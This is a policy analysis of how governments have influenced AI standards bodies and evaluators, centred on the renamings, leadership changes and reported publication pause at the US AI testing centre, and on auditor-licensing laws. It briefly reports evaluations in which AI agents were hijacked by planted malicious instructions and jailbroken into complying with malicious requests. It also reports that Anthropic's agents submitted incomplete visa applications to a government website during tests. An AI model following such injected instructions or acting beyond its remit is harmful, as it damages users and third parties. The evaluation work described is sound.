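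The restriction became widely known on 29 May. The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, as Business Standard's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reports.

Also on 30 May, IETF LLC, which administers the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), announced that it would change nothing, although it was subject to the same American law. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it works in public and publishes its output free online. *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (IETF LLC, 2019) explains that the export rules generally don't apply to information that people publish or submit for open publication. BIS had also issued a temporary licence that covered work on standards for 5G mobile networks.

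IEEE reversed itself on 2 June, issuing new guidance that again allowed Huawei's employees to edit and review papers. Moura (2019), in *A message from the IEEE President*, told members that IEEE had first acted promptly to protect them from legal risk and then sought clarification from the government. He acknowledged that many members had objected. In its published answers to members' questions, IEEE placed peer review under an exemption for published information, like the one the IETF had relied on, but closed technical discussions remained off limits.

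The exemption had been available all along, so IEEE had probably given up more than the law required. Moura credits the talks with the government for the change. The protests may have mattered as much, since they made caution risky for IEEE too, and the order of events doesn't show which had more effect. Nothing suggests that BIS cared who reviewed engineering papers, so this was not capture. Even so, an international society had sorted its reviewers by employer because of one government's dispute with a company. The IETF avoided this largely because it had no closed proceedings. An AI evaluator would find it hard to work that openly, since it may be testing an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge.

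Standards work took much longer to resolve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share low-level technology with Huawei without a licence when contributing to a standard. The exemption applied only to work in bodies that met OMB's definition of a voluntary consensus standards body, and it covered only Huawei and its affiliates, by then 114 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) admits that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards meetings because other companies on the Entity List might be taking part. Standards bodies had also begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

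A second rule, in September 2022, extended the exemption to many other listed companies but left out more than 400 that BIS had listed since June 2020 under different provisions. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. On 18 July 2024, more than five years after the original listing, BIS removed most of this activity from the scope of the export rules. To qualify, the technology must be low-level or concern encryption, and the standard's makers must have published it or intend to publish it.

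BIS justified the change mainly by arguing that losing American influence over standards would threaten national security more than releasing low-level technology. A later administration that weighed those risks differently could narrow the exemption again. The exemption also wouldn't help a committee that kept its protocol for testing biological risks confidential, because the protocol would not meet its publication condition.

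Export controls can also cut evaluators off from the models. The Brennan Center reports that on 12 June 2026, BIS directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend any foreign national's access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Taken literally, that would include testers at the British institute and foreign employees of American evaluators.

### How the means combine

A phone call from the White House has more effect when a standards body has no permanent director. A permanent director can ask for the request in writing or take it to the head of the department. An acting director who hopes to get the permanent job has more to lose by doing either, and a deputy may not know whether they have the authority to refuse. If the calls continue, staff learn to check with the caller before they finish a report, which creates an informal reporting line. The American AI institute is vulnerable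 to this because of its vacancies.

People who hold no office can also influence these decisions. David Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March 2026, but according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he helped persuade Trump in May to hold off on the AI testing order, and dropped his opposition once the administration had shortened the review period.

Formal powers also make hints of retaliation more credible. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Anthropic is a developer, not a standards body, but other companies could see how the government might punish a refusal, even if the courts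 eventually took their side. An official who later asks one of them to accept "voluntary" testing terms, or to stop working with a particular evaluator, may not need to mention consequences. Without an explicit threat, a lawsuit like the NRA's is much harder to bring.

A quorum requirement meant to protect a commission could also let a president disable it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum, a minimum number of members, before a commission may act. The Senate could then block a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. But a president who can remove members at will could also fire enough of them to leave the commission without a quorum, so that it kept its name, budget and statute but could not make decisions.

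Budget cuts and deadlines combine in a similar way. Suppose a department withdraws its experts from a private committee to save money, and the committee falls behind. The department then sets a deadline, the committee misses it, and the department publishes its own standard. Every step has an ordinary explanation, so someone examining each decision separately would probably find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to find out whether the department already planned to set the deadline when it withdrew its experts.

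## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

The American AI institute at NIST has had three names and lost two directors since 2023. Other agencies have taken over some of its work, and officials have reportedly told it to stop publishing. Official documents cover much of this, but the most serious claims rest on anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department creates the AI Safety Institute | Official announcement |
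| February 2025 | The director leaves, and staff fear layoffs | Her own statement; press reports of the layoffs |
| March 2025 | NIST rewrites its agreement with research partners | Press report about a document |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI | Official announcement |
| September 2025 | CAISI publishes its first DeepSeek evaluation | The evaluation itself |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall replaces Collin Burns as the choice for director | Anonymous sources; a Commerce statement |
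| May 2026 | Three more developers agree to testing | Official announcement |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The order itself |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | Anonymous sources |
| Summer 2026 | Fall resigns | Commerce confirmed it |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises a testing framework | Press report; the text is unpublished |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | NIST's website |
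| Autumn 2026 | Staff start reporting informally to a White House office | Two anonymous former officials |

### From safety to standards

The Commerce Department created the institute on President Biden's instructions, to write guidelines for safe AI and test new models. A 2024 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have authorized the institute by statute but never became law.

Little of the institute's testing was public even then. According to MeriTalk, in August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. The institute did publish two joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart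 in late 2024, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly people still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the cuts might put an end to the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

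Nothing in these reports suggests that officials had singled the institute out. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. A cut that selects staff by probationary status does not depend on their findings, so it would not have been capture.

The first reported change to what the institute's partners should study came in March 2025. NIST ran a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that helped the institute develop its methods. Will Knight reported in Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (2025) that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. In it, NIST no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills it wanted from members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". NIST later renamed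 the consortium. A government may choose the topics for a consortium it runs, but unless NIST defines ideological bias in a way others can measure, officials can find it in any answer they dislike.

Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its new tasks were to serve as industry's main government contact for testing and to judge American models partly by comparing them with foreign ones.

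The White House set out those tasks in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

The same plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The framework's advice on diversity concerns how companies should staff their risk teams, and an elected government is entitled to its own view on that. Misinformation is different, because NIST could measure whether a model produces convincing falsehoods. If the guide omits this risk, companies that follow it have less reason to check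 for it. At the end of September 2026, NIST still listed the framework under its old name, alongside a proposal to adapt it for critical infrastructure.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

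The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The differences in security were larger. CAISI's testers tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions during a user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

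Some of the other results are weaker than they look. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The comparison covered only Chinese government propaganda, so it was unlikely to make an American developer look bad. The claim that DeepSeek costs more to use was based on a comparison with a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance. The jailbreaking result also matters less for a model that people can download, because they can remove its safeguards entirely. CAISI conceded this point in a later assessment of GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model (NIST).

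Lutnick claimed much more than the tests showed. He said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests compared one Chinese company's models with those of two American companies, so they can't show this about foreign AI in general. The announcement put his statement above the findings, so many readers would have seen the political conclusion first.

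CAISI's second report on DeepSeek, dated 1 May 2026, has no such statement, and its methods are easier to check. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had made it look about as good as two-month-old American models.

To get a single score for each model, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds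 of success by 10, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so nobody could drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

A different choice of benchmarks could easily have shortened the eight-month gap. DeepSeek V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 46% against 79% on a test of abstract reasoning and 32% against 71% on a test of hacking. CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, but for DeepSeek V4 it had only one benchmark each for abstract reasoning and hacking, and it estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

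Private tests are useful because a developer can train its model on public ones, deliberately or not. But outsiders can't inspect a private test. CAISI built one of the private tests on which DeepSeek V4 did badly, a software engineering test called PortBench, and promised to describe it in detail later.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had reported the opposite about DeepSeek's older models. An agency that only wanted to discredit DeepSeek could have left out the cost comparison.

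### Two choices for director and three new agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's new director. Mitchell, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Associated Press later described this as hiring a director and firing him within days, in a story ABC News republished as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

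Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. No official has said that this is why he lost the job, though it is natural to suspect so. Fall was a plausible choice on his own merits, since he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow it to test their models before release, including in classified settings. The xAI agreement gave CAISI access to a developer that had stayed out of its predecessor's work with industry in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

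By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had published only a few of them, even before it was reportedly told to stop publishing. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, without explaining what had changed.

CAISI also had other work under way. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a project with the non-profit OpenMined on testing models while keeping data confidential, an evaluation partnership with the agency that runs much of federal purchasing, and an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI had a very small budget for all this, but in May 2026 it was gaining access and partners.

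### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention CAISI. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar operations.

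The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, possibly well before the public does.

The Director of the NSA probably decides where the threshold lies or which models pass it, though the order's wording is awkward. It requires the agencies to assess models and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", and the threshold is the only thing that the previous sentence requires anyone to "determine". The Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) instead took this to mean that the director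 decides when sharing is appropriate, but the order doesn't name anyone to decide that.

In practice the NSA will still have a lot of influence, because the whole process is classified and the agency will produce many of the assessments. The order provides for sharing only with developers and researchers. It neither requires nor forbids telling the public whether a model passed, and it gives researchers no right they could enforce in court.

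Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have the staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much more independent of the companies than of the government.

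There are good arguments for giving the NSA this job. Its staff know more about hacking than NIST's do, and a detailed report on what a model can break into could help an attacker. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI can still test whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. But the Congressional Research Service found that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new funding.

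The agencies finished the framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. The threshold for a dangerous cyber capability may have to stay secret, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the terms on which companies volunteer. Unless those terms are published, the public can't tell whether a developer that calls itself a participant has agreed to anything demanding.

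### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's anonymous sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials, and expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

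The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. No document containing the instruction has become public.

According to the Journal, officials were worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic shared some of that worry, and at first limited Mythos to selected organisations that would use it to look for security flaws. A pause while agencies work out what is safe to publish would be reasonable if it had an end date. This pause was to last while agencies implemented the order, which sets no date for finishing that work. Several of the order's deadlines fell within 60 days, but the NSA's benchmarking is supposed to continue indefinitely.

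Officials may also have been competing over who controls AI testing. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross. Some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. If they were right, silencing CAISI would also have removed a source of public results that people could compare with the new group's decisions. Nobody has produced evidence that officials intended this.

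Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and he supported the NSA's involvement in testing. He particularly valued CAISI's public findings on Chinese models, because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. His press office used a firmer title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The letter shows that a senator from the president's party took the reports seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that they were true, since Budd cited the Journal.

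In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI, one of the largest companies that CAISI tests, had asked for the centre to get more money and support. That is some evidence that CAISI did not stop releasing reports simply as a favour to industry, though OpenAI did not necessarily want its own test results published.

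### Did CAISI publish mainly about Chinese models?

CAISI published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after the model's release, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a digest of a South China Morning Post story, dates the release to 16 July 2026. If that is correct, CAISI published the evaluation at least five weeks after the Journal reported the pause.

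ThreatCluster reports that the British institute took part in the evaluation and that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it is based on this one test of 41 tasks.

CAISI had also published NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, about a model from the same company, Moonshot AI. That report and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 all evaluate Chinese models. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which NIST still lists among the institute's publications, date from before the renaming. Since then, American models have appeared in its evaluations mostly for comparison with Chinese models, which fall short of them.

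CAISI's publications already favoured findings about Chinese models before June 2026. The Action Plan openly required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI can download many of them without asking anyone. It gets unreleased American models under agreements that protect the developers' secrets, and a developer could stop providing them if CAISI published damaging results against its wishes. These reasons can explain the pattern without a secret instruction.

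The security argument explains the pattern less well. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and that they block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. An attacker could use that information immediately, because anyone can download GLM-5.2. If publishing this about a Chinese model is safe, publishing a similar verdict about an American model already on sale should often be safe too. The best reply is that CAISI can ask an American developer to fix a problem quietly, but can do little about a downloadable Chinese model except warn people. That justifies delaying the verdict while the developer fixes the problem, but not withholding it permanently.

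None of this shows that CAISI altered a result. Its reports on Chinese models include some favourable findings, such as DeepSeek V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's apparently greater resistance to hijacking than other downloadable Chinese models. They also include scores for American models, which give readers some idea of their performance. But readers can't tell whether an unpublished evaluation found something worse about an American model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but published only a handful, so an unpublished one could have found something worse, though no one has reported such a finding.

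If CAISI found the same dangerous ability in two released models, one Chinese and one American, but announced only the Chinese result and withheld the American one without a stated reason or an end date, it would be much harder to describe the practice as a security measure. Only someone with access to the unpublished evaluations can make that comparison now.

### An acting director and a White House office

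Fall resigned three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed this, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop*). Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

The department had found two candidates in April, so the difficulty of hiring AI experts on a government salary may not explain the vacancy. The acting director also runs all of NIST, so he has limited time to defend one small centre, and any quarrel with the White House puts the larger agency at risk.

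By late October the centre had changed its name again, to CAISSI. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts, and NIST changed its AI web page to match on 30 September. The first renaming had come with new tasks, but this one mainly shows how quickly a scientific agency adopted the president's vocabulary. Researchers had long used "super intelligence" to mean something else, a machine far more capable than any human.

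Two former government officials told the Associated Press, for an article published on 8 November, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy.

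This informal reporting line is a concern even if the White House never asks for a change to a report. The president has lawful authority over the Commerce Department and could have sent instructions to the centre through Lutnick and Raman. That would have left a record and given each of them a chance to object, whereas the informal line bypasses both officials. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. The two former officials described only the reporting line, and the story gives no example of an altered finding.

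Supporters argue that a centre close to the president could gain prominence and money, which it badly needs. Its budget is far smaller than its British counterpart's and has not grown since 2024, when Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. White House backing might also get it the attention of agencies with larger roles under Executive Order 14409. If supporters are right, the centre should get a bigger budget and a permanent director, and publish reports on American models. None of this had happened by the time of the Associated Press story.

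The centre has continued to produce useful work on how to test models. In October Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, such as how to make a particular molecule. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

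DualChem shows what a government partner can contribute. Scale says the government chose to focus on chemistry and brought expertise in security risks, while Scale brought experience in building tests. The questions remain secret so that developers can't train models on them. Scale's policy chief said it was up to the government to analyse the results and decide on policy. But Scale announced the results, so the partnership doesn't show that the centre can publish its own assessment of an American model.

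NIST's draft guidance on uplift tests, issued on 24 November, also concerns methods. Anyone can comment on it until 22 February, and other evaluators can use it without the White House's permission. When NIST publishes a final version, outsiders will be able to compare it with the draft and ask about anything that officials removed, which they cannot do with an evaluation that the centre never releases.

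## Can governments control private AI evaluators and auditors?

Officials can order staff at the NIST institute to hold their reports. They can't do that to METR or Apollo Research, which are private organisations, but they can pressure the companies that give these evaluators access. Some private evaluators may also soon need a government licence.

### Access and money

An outside evaluator usually gets to test a model because the developer volunteers access or pays for the test. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms either way. An unpaid evaluator may still have to accept limits on what it reports, and a paid one has a conflict of interest. Developers have reportedly withheld model details from evaluators and given them very little time to complete their tests.

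An evaluator can protect its funding more easily than its access to models. When Adan and colleagues judged who controlled the resources behind an evaluation, they counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasted, because they assumed the donor could not withdraw it at will. They counted free computing credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's. By this reasoning, METR or Apollo Research would be safest relying on long grants. Such grants would also give a government little influence over their budgets, but they can't buy access to unreleased models.

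A government can also decline to renew an evaluator's testing contract, or refuse its staff the security clearances they need to see classified benchmarks. The agencies that run the classified cyber tests don't have to share their assessments with every evaluator. An excluded evaluator could still run its own tests and publish the results, but if an official replied that the classified results were more reassuring, the evaluator couldn't check that claim.

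Governments can control private evaluators most easily by putting pressure on AI developers. Developers need export licences, and many of them want federal contracts. They can usually end an evaluator's access without giving a reason.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has already put this kind of pressure on a developer. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though a federal judge found the label unconstitutional.

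Anthropic had set those terms itself, so the dispute is evidence of pressure on a developer's own safety rules, not of the capture of a standards body. It matters to evaluators because a developer can also trade away their access. Anthropic held out over weapons and surveillance, but a developer in the same position might give in much sooner over whether an outside tester can publish. The judge's conclusion would be of limited help to that tester, who would still have to prove that officials caused the developer's decision.

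The best evidence that a government had dictated a private evaluator's finding would be a draft report, a final report with a different conclusion, and a record of officials asking for the change. The Anthropic dispute involved nothing like that. Two other federal actions in 2026 don't provide such evidence either. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but CAISI is a government institute, and nobody has shown that officials changed its conclusions. The export directive of 12 June restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models but didn't restrict what testers could conclude about them. A case could easily stay hidden, though, because draft reports seldom become public and many evaluators work under confidentiality terms.

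### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, under growing public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their laboratories, who would have privileges much like an employee's and see models before release. Anthropic has since worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence in doubt, and it isn't clear that they will get enough time or information to do the work well.

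Embedding evaluators within AI developers could still make evaluations much better. Someone who can talk to a developer's staff and read its internal test results may notice problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. But the developer sets the terms of the evaluator's access and can end it in a day. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that embedding will make it seem normal for developers to decide what independent evaluation is for.

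It also leaves a government with fewer people to persuade. An official who wanted an embedded evaluator removed would need to convince only the developer. Hiring a large consulting firm may add another weakness, because such a firm can have government contracts worth far more to it than an AI evaluation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to a copy of the agreement that Hindustan Times describes, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also said they would try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

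Whether a model works as intended is an odd test for a safety audit. Suppose a developer trains a model to find security flaws so that its customers can fix them. If the model finds flaws very well, an auditor could say it works as intended without asking what a criminal could do with it.

The accord is voluntary. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it and never hired an auditor would break no law. The FTC might act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance, because it has power over deceptive claims to consumers. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

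### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
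- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what the government should do about AI's risks.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Clayton said the meeting also set out "a protocol and path" for ensuring companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The charter calls for dealing with AI threats without overregulating, and Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can handle the harms (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

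In these accounts the Force coordinates and recommends, and none mentions a power to appoint, license or dismiss an auditor. But if the protocol ends up defining who counts as an independent auditor, the Force will have a good deal of influence over audits, because companies that want to please the White House are unlikely to hire an auditor who doesn't meet that definition.

Clayton already talks like a regulator. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk reports that Clayton said "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Few people would object to that request, but he didn't say what legal power he was relying on, and an official could instruct a company about its auditors in the same way.

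The members of the Force also have power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate developers, and Michael works for the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has a central role in the classified tests.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. The task force will work with Clayton, but that job doesn't include supervising auditors.

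### Lenient auditors

The best argument for licensing auditors is that companies will otherwise choose lenient ones. Developers now pick and pay for their own evaluations, so evaluators risk losing a customer if they fail its model and can expect more work if they pass it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this rewards evaluators for flattering results. Even if every evaluator were honest, the strict ones would tend to go out of business. A licensing agency could keep incompetent firms out and revoke the licenses of those that pass every model.

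Licensing evaluators and auditors doesn't stop developers from shopping around among the licensed firms. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the government had designated the credit-rating agencies that banks shopped among before 2008.

Recent state laws leave room for the same behaviour. California's SB 813 lets an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state designates to check AI systems, take payment from the company it assesses. The payment must be at market rates and can't depend on the result, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But an IVO that hopes for a second contract still has a reason to be lenient.

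The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which enacted HB 5222, may make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator. Each applicant to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the metrics and targets it will use. A developer could compare the approved IVOs and hire the one whose definition its model already meets. The state can reject applicants whose definitions are too weak, but only if its officials can identify them.

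Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body assign evaluators to companies and pay them out of company fees. That would stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. It would also create a new means of control, because the body could punish a strict evaluator by assigning it no work while leaving its licence in place.

Even a strict audit has little effect if nobody has to act on it. Anthropic has floated a draft bill in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that rule, an auditor could report a serious but smaller danger without triggering government action.

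### Who grants the licences?

| Scheme | Status | Who designates | Who can revoke | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, by registration | The same agency, after notice | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Its commissioner | No |
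| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | No authority specified | No licence specified | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Presumably Commerce | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly CAISI | Presumably CAISI | Provides for audits every six months |

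The entries for Illinois and the two federal proposals follow the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues. That comparison doesn't cover who could revoke a federal licence, but the body that grants a licence can usually withdraw it.

Under SB 813, one of California's two separate systems, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and write procedures for suspending or terminating them. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in applications and audit reports, and cybersecurity lapses, all of which an outsider could check. It must also consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, which leaves more room for argument.

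AB 1405 covers anyone who audits whether a company's controls on an AI system comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register before offering their services. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but must first give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency decides how an auditor may contest a removal, so it could end up judging its own decision. METR probably wouldn't need to register to run a dangerous-capability test that a developer had volunteered for, because the result wouldn't be used to determine compliance with state law.

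Some sensible safeguards in AB 1405 could also give officials a pretext for acting against auditors. A registered auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the audited company, had a significant role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies, so a rule like this may exclude some of the best candidates. If the agency enforced it only against auditors whose findings it disliked, each decision would look proper by itself.

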